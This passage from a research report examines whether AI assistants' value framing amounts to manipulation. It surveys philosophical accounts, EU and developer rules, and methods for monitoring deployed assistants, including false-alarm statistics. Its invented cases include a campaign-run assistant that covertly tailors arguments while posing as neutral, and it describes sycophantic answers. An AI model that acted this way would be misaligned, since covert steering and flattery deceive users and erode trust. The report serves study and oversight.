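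The table assumes that the tenth conversation has as much effect as the first. This overstates the effect of later conversations, because a consideration the user has already heard nine times can't gain much more weight. The table also assumes that friends, news and other sources don't counteract the assistant's influence.

The accumulated effect also depends on how each conversation's effect fades. If 60% disappeared within days and the other 40% were permanent, 12 monthly conversations would leave 12 × 0.4, or 4.8 points, and the total would keep growing. Researchers can't distinguish this from steady decay with a single measurement after a month. They need at least two follow-ups, for instance after one month and after three.

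If the value shift that Rahman and colleagues found really disappears by the next task, it would hardly accumulate, but it could recur. A person who talks to an assistant before every career decision might give ambition a little extra weight each time and end up with a different career without any lasting change in values.

Even an effect that lasts only until the day of the decision could matter when added up over many users. In Van Green's survey, 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. In a city with a million voters, that would be 80,000 people. If their assistants moved 1 in 100 of them from one candidate to the other, 800 votes would switch and the margin would shift by 1,600, or 0.16 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race.

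This calculation assumes the assistants push in the same direction. The lean the AI judges found in all six sets of answers gives this some support. But the Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, which would push Democrats and Republicans apart and leave the total nearly unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the control group wasn't significant (p = 0.07). A large number of users also doesn't make the effect more certain, since Aldahoul and colleagues' interval still includes zero after multiplying by 80,000.

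A proper test would randomly assign people to assistants with different emphases for several months, and vary how often they discuss a given issue. Researchers would ask about opinions and value weights every few weeks, and again after people had stopped using the assistant, to see which changes lasted. They would also need the conversation logs to count conversations per issue, which is the most important figure and the least known. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the study would need about 6,300 people per group, or about 2,300 if opinions at the start and end correlate at 0.8.

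Developers could get similar evidence more cheaply when they release a new model in stages. Slant changes between versions. In Aldahoul and colleagues' data, GPT-4's answers had a net liberal lean of 2 points, compared with 9 for GPT-3.5. If a developer chose at random which users got the new version first, researchers could survey both groups after a few months and see whether their opinions differed.

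## Deciding whether an influence is manipulation or legitimate persuasion

Measuring a change in opinion doesn't show whether the change is acceptable. A resident who turns against a shelter after reading about its cost may have learned something she needed to know, or she may have been manipulated. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else makes an influence manipulative, so whether value framing counts as manipulation often depends on which account a reviewer uses.

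The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers think it is always wrong. Manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden may be justified, although it would be better to get the answer some other way. An assistant has no comparable justification for manipulating users in a dispute about a homeless shelter, so the harder question here is whether its answer is manipulative at all.

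### What makes an influence manipulative

The common idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason covers hardly anything beyond its usual example, subliminal advertising. People imagine that a hidden message to drink Coke sends viewers to the fridge without a thought, though real subliminal messages are almost certainly much weaker. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about it, and so has a resident who reads the thrift answer and wonders what else the city could do with $3 million. A definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it would make graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview manipulative.

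Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. Their fuller definition adds that the influence is intentional and exploits a weakness in how the person makes decisions. Value framing can easily be hidden, since a user who sees only an answer framed around thrift has nothing to compare it with. But a lot of manipulation is open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as a similar counterexample and conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes fails.

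Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Noggle also includes attention, which falls short when a person dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. This norm fits value framing better than anything in the other two accounts. The thrift answer could be true in every sentence and still trick a resident into thinking about the price per bed when something else matters more.

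To apply the norm, someone has to decide how much attention the price deserves, and auditors face the same problem when they choose a baseline. Philosophers also disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle holds that manipulators try to induce what they themselves regard as a fault, while Jason Hanna and others think it must actually be a fault. Suppose a city finance officer sincerely believes that only cost matters and writes the assistant's instructions accordingly. The officer isn't manipulating anyone on Noggle's view, but may be on Hanna's.

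*Interpersonal Manipulation* credits the trickery account with avoiding the counterexamples to accounts based on hidden influence and bypassed reason, but rejects it. The trickery account has trouble explaining nagging and peer pressure, which apply pressure without tricking anyone. Noggle's newer theory, from 2025, is that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement.

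Moti Gorin argues instead that a manipulator can leave the target's reasoning intact and even offer good reasons. In one of his examples, a politician uses biblical references so that religious conservatives will see him as one of them. The voters use their reason, and the plan depends on it. Gorin concludes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A speaker tracks reasons if the message would change when the reasons do. Suppose a campaigner for the shelter tells thrifty residents about savings on ambulance calls and compassionate ones about the people in doorways. Both may be good reasons, but if the campaigner would have found something persuasive to say even about a badly planned shelter, the campaigner isn't tracking reasons.

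The obvious objection is that lawyers do this every day, and a jury that knows who hired them has little reason to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another difficulty. There are several kinds of reasons (moral, prudential and so on), and it isn't clear which of them an honest influence has to track.

Michael Klenk relaxes the requirement that the failure be deliberate. On his account, manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reason to do what the manipulators want. An advertiser who picks whichever slogan sells best, without asking why it sells, would count as a manipulator.

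Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion in a democracy are stricter than any of these. They rule out appealing to reasons the speaker doesn't accept, which would exclude much moral reframing. A liberal who argues for same-sex marriage on patriotic grounds would meet the conditions only if patriotism is also one of the liberal's own reasons.

### Accounts written for AI

Most of these theories assume a manipulator with intentions. An assistant may have none in the relevant sense, and its developer may not know about the slant. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of the trickery account, because manipulation by AI may emerge without anyone planning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes for a candidate. Such an algorithm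 could easily end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers can respond by dropping the requirement of intention, denying that the system manipulates, calling its influence "manipulation-like", or blaming the designer for not taking enough care.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the concept into four parts.

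- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Suppose raters score an answer about the shelter more highly because it has convinced them. Training then rewards convincing people. If the raters simply like answers that open with a number, the model may learn to stress cost without any incentive to change minds.
- **Intent.** The system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how to reach some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this.
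- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires this. If people know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it, it is persuasion, and if they know but don't assent, it is coercion.
- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Harm is the hardest of the four parts to apply, because "otherwise" could mean several things. A resident who hadn't asked an assistant might have read the local paper, talked to a neighbour or never thought about the shelter. Carroll and colleagues point out that any choice of comparison involves a value judgement, particularly if people's views would have drifted left or right without the system. They don't settle on a definition, so two reviewers could agree about all four parts and still disagree about whether an assistant is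 manipulative.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, call an output manipulative if it is likely to convince people, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the quality or independence of their decisions. Their definition does not require intent. They also distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process. Someone who develops an eating disorder after following good dietary advice has been harmed by the outcome. Manipulation harms people through the process, even when the outcome is good.

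El-Sayed and colleagues then rank mechanisms of persuasion by how likely each is to harm the process. Deception and tactics such as fearmongering rank highest. Framing and cherry-picking are in the middle, because anyone who gives information has to organise it, and this is manipulative only in some cases, such as when it distracts from the most relevant facts. Personalisation ranks lowest. They consider it ordinary rational persuasion when someone encouraging people to take the train stresses speed to those in a hurry and the environment to those worried about their carbon footprint. They acknowledge that the ranking isn't exact and that personalisation can make manipulative tactics more effective.

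The train example looks worse on Gorin's account, because the persuader decided on the train in advance and chooses reasons to fit the listener. Whether this is acceptable may depend on whether the persuader would stop recommending the train if it turned out to be a bad choice for that person, which nobody can tell from the message alone.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges a statement by its effect on people's beliefs and choices, regardless of intention or method. He compares these with what people would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, after seeing all the publicly available information on the question and having enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse in these conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to make them choose something that, in these conditions, they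 would consider worse than what they would have chosen without the statement.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that a proposed shelter would increase crime, and would settle on 20% after studying the evidence for a week. An answer is deceptive if it leaves her estimate further from 20% than it was. Raising it to 40% or lowering it to 5% is therefore deceptive, but lowering it to 25% isn't. A deceptive answer doesn't have to contain a false statement. In one of Tarsney's examples, a carmaker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about someone who tries to stop a friend from flying by listing real plane crashes.

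Tarsney uses the person's own informed view as the standard because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what everyone should believe. Under his test, an assistant could count as deceptive if it hid evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that users would reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. He also holds that influence can be manipulative even when people notice it, since advertisements can manipulate viewers who know they are watching advertisements.

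Unlike most philosophical tests, this one is measurable in principle. Researchers could record what people think before and after using an assistant, and again after a long period of study. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for each model. Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls is an approximation that takes less work, and its results are fairly encouraging about unsteered assistants. But it compares average shifts on each proposal, so it can't show whether any particular user was better or worse off.

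The test is harder to apply to values than to facts. Information about the shelter has to come in some order and under some headings, so even the semi-ideal conditions involve framing. Two people with the same values and information might weigh cost and compassion differently because one started with the budget and the other with interviews of people sleeping outdoors. More time to think may not remove that difference.

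### The defence of framing

Defenders of framing point out that nobody can avoid it. A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to mention one first. An assistant that describes the shelter also has to start and stop somewhere, and it can't give every consideration the same prominence, so choosing an order deliberately seems no worse than choosing one by accident.

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a story about a crowded subway car to answer the objection that some influence is unavoidable. Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't help bumping into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door as it closes. The deliberate bump isn't excused just because some bumping was unavoidable. Similarly, an answer has to emphasize something, but that doesn't justify choosing the emphasis that wins support for one side. This argument applies only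 to deliberate framing. A developer who doesn't know that its assistant stresses thrift is like a passenger who bumps people by accident. Once an audit has shown that the assistant always stresses thrift, leaving it unchanged is harder to excuse.

A better defence is that a frame can reveal a real reason. In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under different descriptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend has to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. He can describe this as obeying a goddess or as murdering his child. He knows that these are the same act, but each description brings out a reason that the other obscures, so he understands his choice better with both. The safety answer can likewise reveal a reason to a resident who hadn't thought about the school.

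People also usually endorse the values that a frame invokes. A resident who cares about public money isn't wronged when an assistant reminds her of it, and she might be annoyed if it didn't. Nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food by health instead of taste, but few shoppers would call them manipulative. Emphasis can also be informative, because what a speaker stresses may reveal what an informed person considers important.

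All this is a good defence of framing in general, but a weaker defence of giving a user only one frame. Agamemnon sees his dilemma only because he holds both descriptions in mind. If each frame reveals a reason, an answer with three frames reveals more than an answer with one, so the argument favours the balanced version. A user can also endorse a value without endorsing the weight an answer gives it. The resident may agree that thrift matters and still object to an answer that led her to count it twice as heavily as she otherwise would have.

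Value framing is more worrying from an assistant than from a neighbour with strong opinions. The neighbour is one of many people in town with a view, whereas a popular assistant may open with the same consideration for everyone who asks. Because the chats are private, few users will see the answer that someone else got or one that starts from another value. Users also know roughly where the neighbour stands, but they probably expect an assistant to be more like a reference book. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties. By that standard, the same paragraph could be acceptable from a campaigner and unacceptable from an assistant that people consult as a neutral source.

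Tarsney uses a similar argument to defend stricter standards for AI than for people. We tolerate mild deception in advertising and politics because we expect it and because the people involved are about equally able to mislead each other. Neither condition holds for a system that many people trust and that can tailor messages to millions of them. El-Sayed and colleagues add that an assistant can adjust its approach as the user responds, and that no human reviews most conversations. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, worry that influence built into a chatbot's defaults is so ordinary that people stop noticing it.

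These are good reasons for a developer to take more care than a neighbour would. They don't show that a particular answer is manipulative, since the thrift answer influences the millionth resident who reads it in the same way as the first. They also don't settle which emphasis would be neutral, because that still depends on the choice of baseline.

### Four versions of the shelter answer

The cases below are invented. Every factual statement in them is true, so they differ only in emphasis, purpose and openness.

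1. **Balanced.** A resident asks whether the city should build the shelter. The assistant describes what it would do for people sleeping outdoors, what it would cost and what the neighbours fear about safety. It gives each point similar space and leaves the weighing to her.
2. **Requested.** She asks for the best case for the shelter on value for money. The assistant argues that case and mentions that it has left out the other side.
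3. **Covertly matched.** A group campaigning for the shelter runs an assistant that it presents as a neutral guide to city services. The instructions are to find out what each user cares about and win their support on those terms. A man who has complained about taxes reads about savings on ambulance calls, and a woman who volunteers at a soup kitchen reads about people in doorways. Neither of them knows about the instructions.
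4. **Unintended lean.** A general-purpose assistant appeals to thrift in 78% of its answers about the shelter and usually opens with the cost. Nobody at the developer chose this or has noticed it.

| Account | Balanced | Requested | Covertly matched | Unintended lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly defined | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | No | Yes | No, because nobody intends it |
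| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | No | Yes, because users take it for impartial advice | No, because nobody is trying to trick them |
| Not tracking reasons (Gorin) | No | Arguable | Yes | No, because nothing about it is deliberate |
| Lack of care (Klenk) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer didn't care what the emphasis did |
| Carroll and colleagues | No | No | Probably, though the harm is debatable | Undecided |
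| El-Sayed and colleagues | No | No | Depends on what it misrepresents or leaves out | Depends on what it distracts from |
| Tarsney | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect |

These verdicts apply the accounts to cases that their proponents didn't discuss, and some are open to dispute. For example, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as manipulation only if it exploits a weakness. A concern about taxes isn't a weakness, but trusting a guide that claims to be neutral could be one.

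The covertly matched answers are manipulative on nearly every account that considers the speaker's purpose. Suppose the campaign group put its name at the top of the chat and said it wanted the shelter built. The assistant would still match its arguments to each user, but the influence would no longer be hidden, and users could discount the arguments. The assistant would resemble a canvasser who says which organisation sent her and listens before making her case. This might still be manipulation on Gorin's account, but not on the others. The original answers are therefore manipulative mainly because their purpose is concealed, and much less because the arguments are matched to each user's values.

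This suggests a simple test for deliberate framing, which is to imagine telling the user about it. The man who complained about taxes would probably be angry to learn why he had read about ambulance calls, while the woman who asked for the best case on value for money would learn nothing new. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for recommendation systems, where a company could ask people who have changed whether they approve of the change. They warn that this still requires some value judgements, because some stated preferences may conflict with the company's interests and others may be unethical to respect.

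A woman who asks for a one-sided argument, finds it convincing and signs a petition that she would have rejected after more thought has made a worse choice because of the assistant. Under Tarsney's definition, the answer is manipulative if it tends to have that effect, even though she asked for it and knew it would be one-sided. Most people would call that her own mistake. The balanced answer could also fail his test, for instance if one of its three points were less important than a fourth that it left out. Tarsney himself summarises his definitions as forms of "misleadingness", which fits both cases better than "manipulation" does. His test is the best available way to find out whether an answer served a user well, but a reviewer needs another account to decide whether anyone manipulated her.

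The accounts differ most on unintended slants, which are also the most common case if unsteered assistants have slants. On the older accounts, these aren't manipulation, because nobody intended the emphasis. But a user who gives too much weight to cost has the same distorted view whether or not someone planned it. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without intending to, when they want a certain result and are reckless about how they get it. Her argument helps with an operator who tells an assistant to increase sign-ups and doesn't check how it does so, but it doesn't obviously cover a developer who didn't want users to hold any particular opinion about shelters.

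Klenk's focus on care seems the most useful approach here because it bases the verdict on what the developer did to detect the lean and what it did afterwards. A developer that tests for slant but misses this one has made an error, while one that never tests, or that finds the lean and keeps it because users like short answers about money, comes closer to manipulation. Until a reviewer knows which of these happened, "slant" is a more accurate word than "manipulation".

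It may not matter much whether a reviewer calls an influence "manipulation". Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and then asking whether that feature is a problem. The complaint about an unintended lean in an assistant's value framing is that it leads users to neglect things they care about. A developer can accept that complaint and fix the lean without admitting to manipulation.

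### The rules in force

The law and the developers' own rules draw the line in different places.

| Rule | Covertly matched answer | Unintended lean | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Banned only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely | Almost certainly allowed | Public authorities |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Conflicts with a ban on targeted manipulation | Conflicts with the aim of supporting users' own choices | OpenAI |
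| Anthropic's constitution | Not allowed | Conflicts with the guidance on balance | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Covered only if the potential harm is severe | Not covered | Google DeepMind |

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The distortion has to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, from the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the ban applies only if a system meets all of these conditions.

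For the covertly matched answers, that condition is probably harm. The campaign's assistant conceals its purpose and may well change what people do, such as whether they sign a petition. But it would be difficult to show that supporting a shelter for 120 people caused anyone significant harm. The same technique in an assistant that sold unsuitable loans could meet every condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, but because the ban requires harm, it does not cover many intrusions on autonomy. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the law applies only when a harmful process also leads to a harmful outcome.

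The word "purposefully" also makes it harder to apply the Act to an unintended lean. However, the Act covers effects as well as objectives, and under its recitals a provider or deployer doesn't have to intend the harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, for example based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or effects that someone should have foreseen. A court that accepted foreseeable effects might apply the Act to some unintended manipulation, though opening with the cost of a shelter would still fall far short of that.

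The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) help to interpret the ban by distinguishing manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. The balanced and requested answers clearly fit that description, but the covertly matched ones don't. The guidelines aren't binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes in *Prohibited AI practices*. A system that doesn't qualify as persuasion is illegal only if it also meets the other conditions.

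Of the developers' rules, only Google DeepMind's have a general requirement of significant harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, commits the company not to let them be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that these prohibitions are unchanged in the version of 29 October 2026. The campaign's assistant would seem to violate them, since it targets each user with a hidden purpose.

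According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. This is very close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but OpenAI adds that a model shouldn't treat its prediction of a user's decision as a decision the user has already made.

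That restriction matters for value framing. A model might predict that a resident would oppose the shelter if she thought about it for a week, and then stress the cost so that she reaches that view sooner. This might pass Tarsney's test, because the answer would move her towards her own informed view. Under the Model Spec, the model should mention the overlooked cost and let her do the thinking. OpenAI's rule therefore protects her reasoning as well as her conclusion. An earlier edition, from February 2025, dealt with framing more directly. It prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and listed selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as ways of doing so.

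Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should never try to create a false impression, whether through false statements, technically true ones, deceptive framing or selective emphasis. It may influence people by sharing evidence, giving arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest when these appeals are accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. The campaign's assistant fails that test, but the requested answer is allowed because the honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions, not to a persuasive essay that both Claude and the user understand as one.

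The constitution is less clear about the unintended lean. An answer that opens with the cost and then gives all the other facts doesn't mislead users about the facts, though it may mislead them about what is at stake. The guidance that Claude should be balanced on contested questions is more relevant. Anthropic's reason for it is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic uses this argument from scale to justify extra care, without claiming that every nudge is manipulative. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. Rules are probably easier for a reviewer to check, but no list of rules will cover every way to stress one value over another.

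In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its internal rules for severe risks. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The campaign for the shelter falls far short of that threshold. The company's research also covers smaller effects. In an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, counting tactics was a poor guide to influence, which suggests that a rule against a list of tactics could miss influential answers. For example, such a rule would allow an assistant to open calmly with the cost every time.

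## Monitoring deployed assistants with value detection

An audit describes an assistant at one moment. Afterwards, operators change their instructions, developers release new models, and the assistant's memory grows, so someone has to keep checking its answers. Value detection can label thousands of answers, but a label shows only that a text appeals to a value and perhaps whether the text presents that value as served or harmed. Whether an answer manipulates anyone depends on facts outside the text, such as what the operator wanted and what the user knew.

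In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) built a detector that classifies a text as agreeing with a value statement, contradicting it or doing neither. They warn against attributing the detected values to the text's author or using them to make moral judgements. A value label also reveals little about which side a text takes. When they had GPT-4 write comments for and against standardised tests in college admissions, the comments on both sides strongly supported fair admissions. A monitor therefore has to record each answer's conclusion separately from the values detected in it.

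### A monitoring procedure

1. Choose a dozen or so contested issues, and write down in advance what difference would count as a problem.
2. Collect answers from matched test accounts, from real conversations, or from both. Matched accounts ask the same questions in the same words and differ in one respect, such as whether the user has complained about taxes or volunteered at a soup kitchen. They give the cleaner comparison, but only real conversations show what people ask. Group real users by what they have said about themselves. Huang and colleagues recorded only the values that users stated explicitly, partly to protect their privacy.
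3. Label the values in each answer and, separately, its conclusion (for, against or no side). Use different labellers or prompts for the two jobs, because a labeller who knows that an answer favours the shelter may be quicker to find compassion in it. Have the detector quote the words behind each label, as the system by de la Cruz and colleagues does, so that a person can check it quickly.
4. Compare the groups issue by issue. With 12 issues and ten values there are 120 comparisons, and about six will look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Repeat any striking result with new questions.
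5. Send cases to human reviewers, who should read the whole conversation without knowing which group it came from. Include a random sample of answers that the detector didn't flag, or nobody will know what it misses.

### What the pattern across users suggests

Comparing the values and conclusions in answers to different users gives a clue to why the answers differ. The diagnostic below is this report's inference from how three behaviours differ, and nobody has validated it. The numbers are invented. Each assistant gives 400 answers about the shelter to an account with a history of complaints about taxes and 400 to a soup-kitchen volunteer's account.

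| Assistant | Appeals to thrift (taxpayer / volunteer) | Favours the shelter (taxpayer / volunteer) | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% / 35% | 71% / 70% | Audience-matched persuasion |
| B | 80% / 35% | 28% / 74% | Sycophancy |
| C | 78% / 77% | 30% / 31% | A default lean |

Assistant A gives the two users different reasons for the same conclusion, which may be an attempt to persuade them or just good explanation. If the shelter would both save money and help people, each user may have received a sound answer to the concern they raised. Some variation is normal, since Huang and colleagues found that Claude's values depended heavily on the task, with "healthy boundaries" coming up unusually often in relationship advice. A reviewer can test assistant A by changing the facts, such as by tripling the cost of the shelter and halving the number of beds. If the assistant still argues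 for the shelter to both users and only changes its reasons, persuasion becomes the more likely explanation.

Assistant B seems to tell users what they want to hear. But its answers may differ because users asked for different things, or because good advice depends on what they value. Someone who puts family first should perhaps get different advice about a job in another city than someone who puts career first. Changing only the user's stated opinion helps distinguish these explanations.

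Assistant C treats everyone alike, so comparing users can't show whether its emphasis is reasonable. The emphasis may be justified if the evidence favours one answer or one consideration matters most. For example, an assistant that stresses safety to everyone who asks about mixing two medicines doesn't have a slant. To judge Assistant C, the reviewer needs an outside baseline, which is difficult to choose.

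The conclusion can also vary while the values stay the same, because opposing answers can appeal to the same value. The labels for served and harmed would show this.

The diagnostic works poorly when most answers take no side, as with the models Aldahoul and colleagues tested. Every user then gets the same conclusion, but there is no position for the values to support. It is then better to compare how many appeals to values favor the shelter and how many oppose it. Judging whether two conclusions are the same also requires a margin, because with 400 answers per account, the difference between them is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

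### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 1 in 200 conversations contains the problem a monitor is looking for. The detector flags 80% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity). Out of 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
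| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 400 of the 5,375 flagged conversations, or about 7%, are true cases. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 450 hours to read them all.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, since only 9% of the flags would be correct even if it caught every true case. Raising specificity to 99.6% would make half of them correct. Requiring agreement from a second detector with the same error rates as the original would make 56% of flags correct but miss 36% of true cases. Those figures hold only if the two detectors make mistakes independently, and two language models will often misclassify the same sentence.

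Monitoring topics where the problem is common also raises the share of flags that are correct. If 8% of conversations on a topic contain the problem, 58% of the original detector's flags on that topic are correct.

Although only 7% of flagged conversations contain the problem, a flagged conversation is about 15 times as likely to contain it as an average one. The flags are a reasonable way to choose what a person reads next, but a bad reason to suspend an operator automatically or to tell a user that an assistant has manipulated them.

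### How many answers it takes to see a small change

Totals are more forgiving, because false alarms matter less when they occur at the same rate in both groups. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model appeals to thrift in 52% of its answers instead of 50%. For a difference d between two shares near one half, the sample-size formula for experiments becomes

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 ÷ d² = 3.92 ÷ d²

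With d = 0.02, the formula gives about 9,800 answers from each model. The detector from the previous example would shrink the difference to 1.5 points, because it would measure 50% as 42.5% (80% of the true cases plus 5% of the others) and 52% as 44%. With d = 0.015, the formula gives about 17,400 answers from each model.

The formula treats every answer as independent. If each user contributes five answers and these correlate at 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 31,000 answers. A developer can easily collect that many, but an outside group with test accounts probably can't. Outside groups should look for larger differences, because detecting a true gap of 10 points with this detector takes only about 700 answers per group.

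The detector's accuracy can change when the model does, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. If the new model's appeals to thrift are more explicit, the detector might catch 83% of them instead of 80%. The measured share would then rise from 42.5% to 44% even though the true share was still 50%. People therefore have to label a fresh sample by hand whenever the model changes.

Aggregate statistics can show patterns in an assistant's general behavior, such as whether a new version emphasizes different values, whether two groups of users get different emphasis, or whether a correction worked. An alert about a single conversation is useful when a person will read the conversation before anyone acts and can find decisive evidence in it, such as an operator's instruction to conceal a campaign's purpose. A single answer rarely contains such evidence of value framing, so most monitoring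 of it should use aggregate statistics.

### Anthropic's study of distorted value judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations held on Anthropic's consumer site during one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They consider a value judgement distorted if it doesn't fit the person's own values. In one example, an assistant subtly pressures someone who cares about a forest, and the person decides that economic needs should override protecting it.

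A transcript seldom reveals what a person's values are, so the researchers rated the potential for distortion. Anthropic published these approximate rates for value judgements:

| Potential for distortion | What it looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on Claude to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
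| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |

The moderate and severe cases together come to about 1 in 190, close to the 1 in 200 in the worked example. But the scale measures how far users delegate their judgement, not how an answer distributes emphasis, and a resident who asks one question and gets the thrift answer hasn't delegated any judgement. The moderate and severe cases mostly involved explicit verdicts, such as calling a user's partner "toxic", and users had nearly always asked for them.

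The check on the ratings was limited to one person, who rated 50 English conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The 50 conversations also included extra severe cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If it did so for 1 in 4,200, half of the severe ratings for value judgements would be false.

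The rating for users who treat Claude as a master also mistakenly included conversations in which users made Claude call them master. Sharma and colleagues advise against reading their figures as precise estimates.

A monitor could still get far fewer false alerts by concentrating on topics where the potential for distortion is more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

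The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably become distorted. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because their method could detect distortion only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, and someone who has accepted a frame has no reason to complain about it. User ratings don't reliably reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more thumbs-up than average.

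Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges. They could miss an assistant that stresses the same value to the same person every week.

### Datasets of manipulative conversations

Researchers have mostly drawn examples for training manipulation detectors from conversations between people. *MentalManip* (2024) uses film dialogue. Language models tested on it tended to mistake toxic language in general for manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses transcripts of reality shows, labelled by five college students who agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.43) and found accusation, denial and feigned innocence hard to judge.

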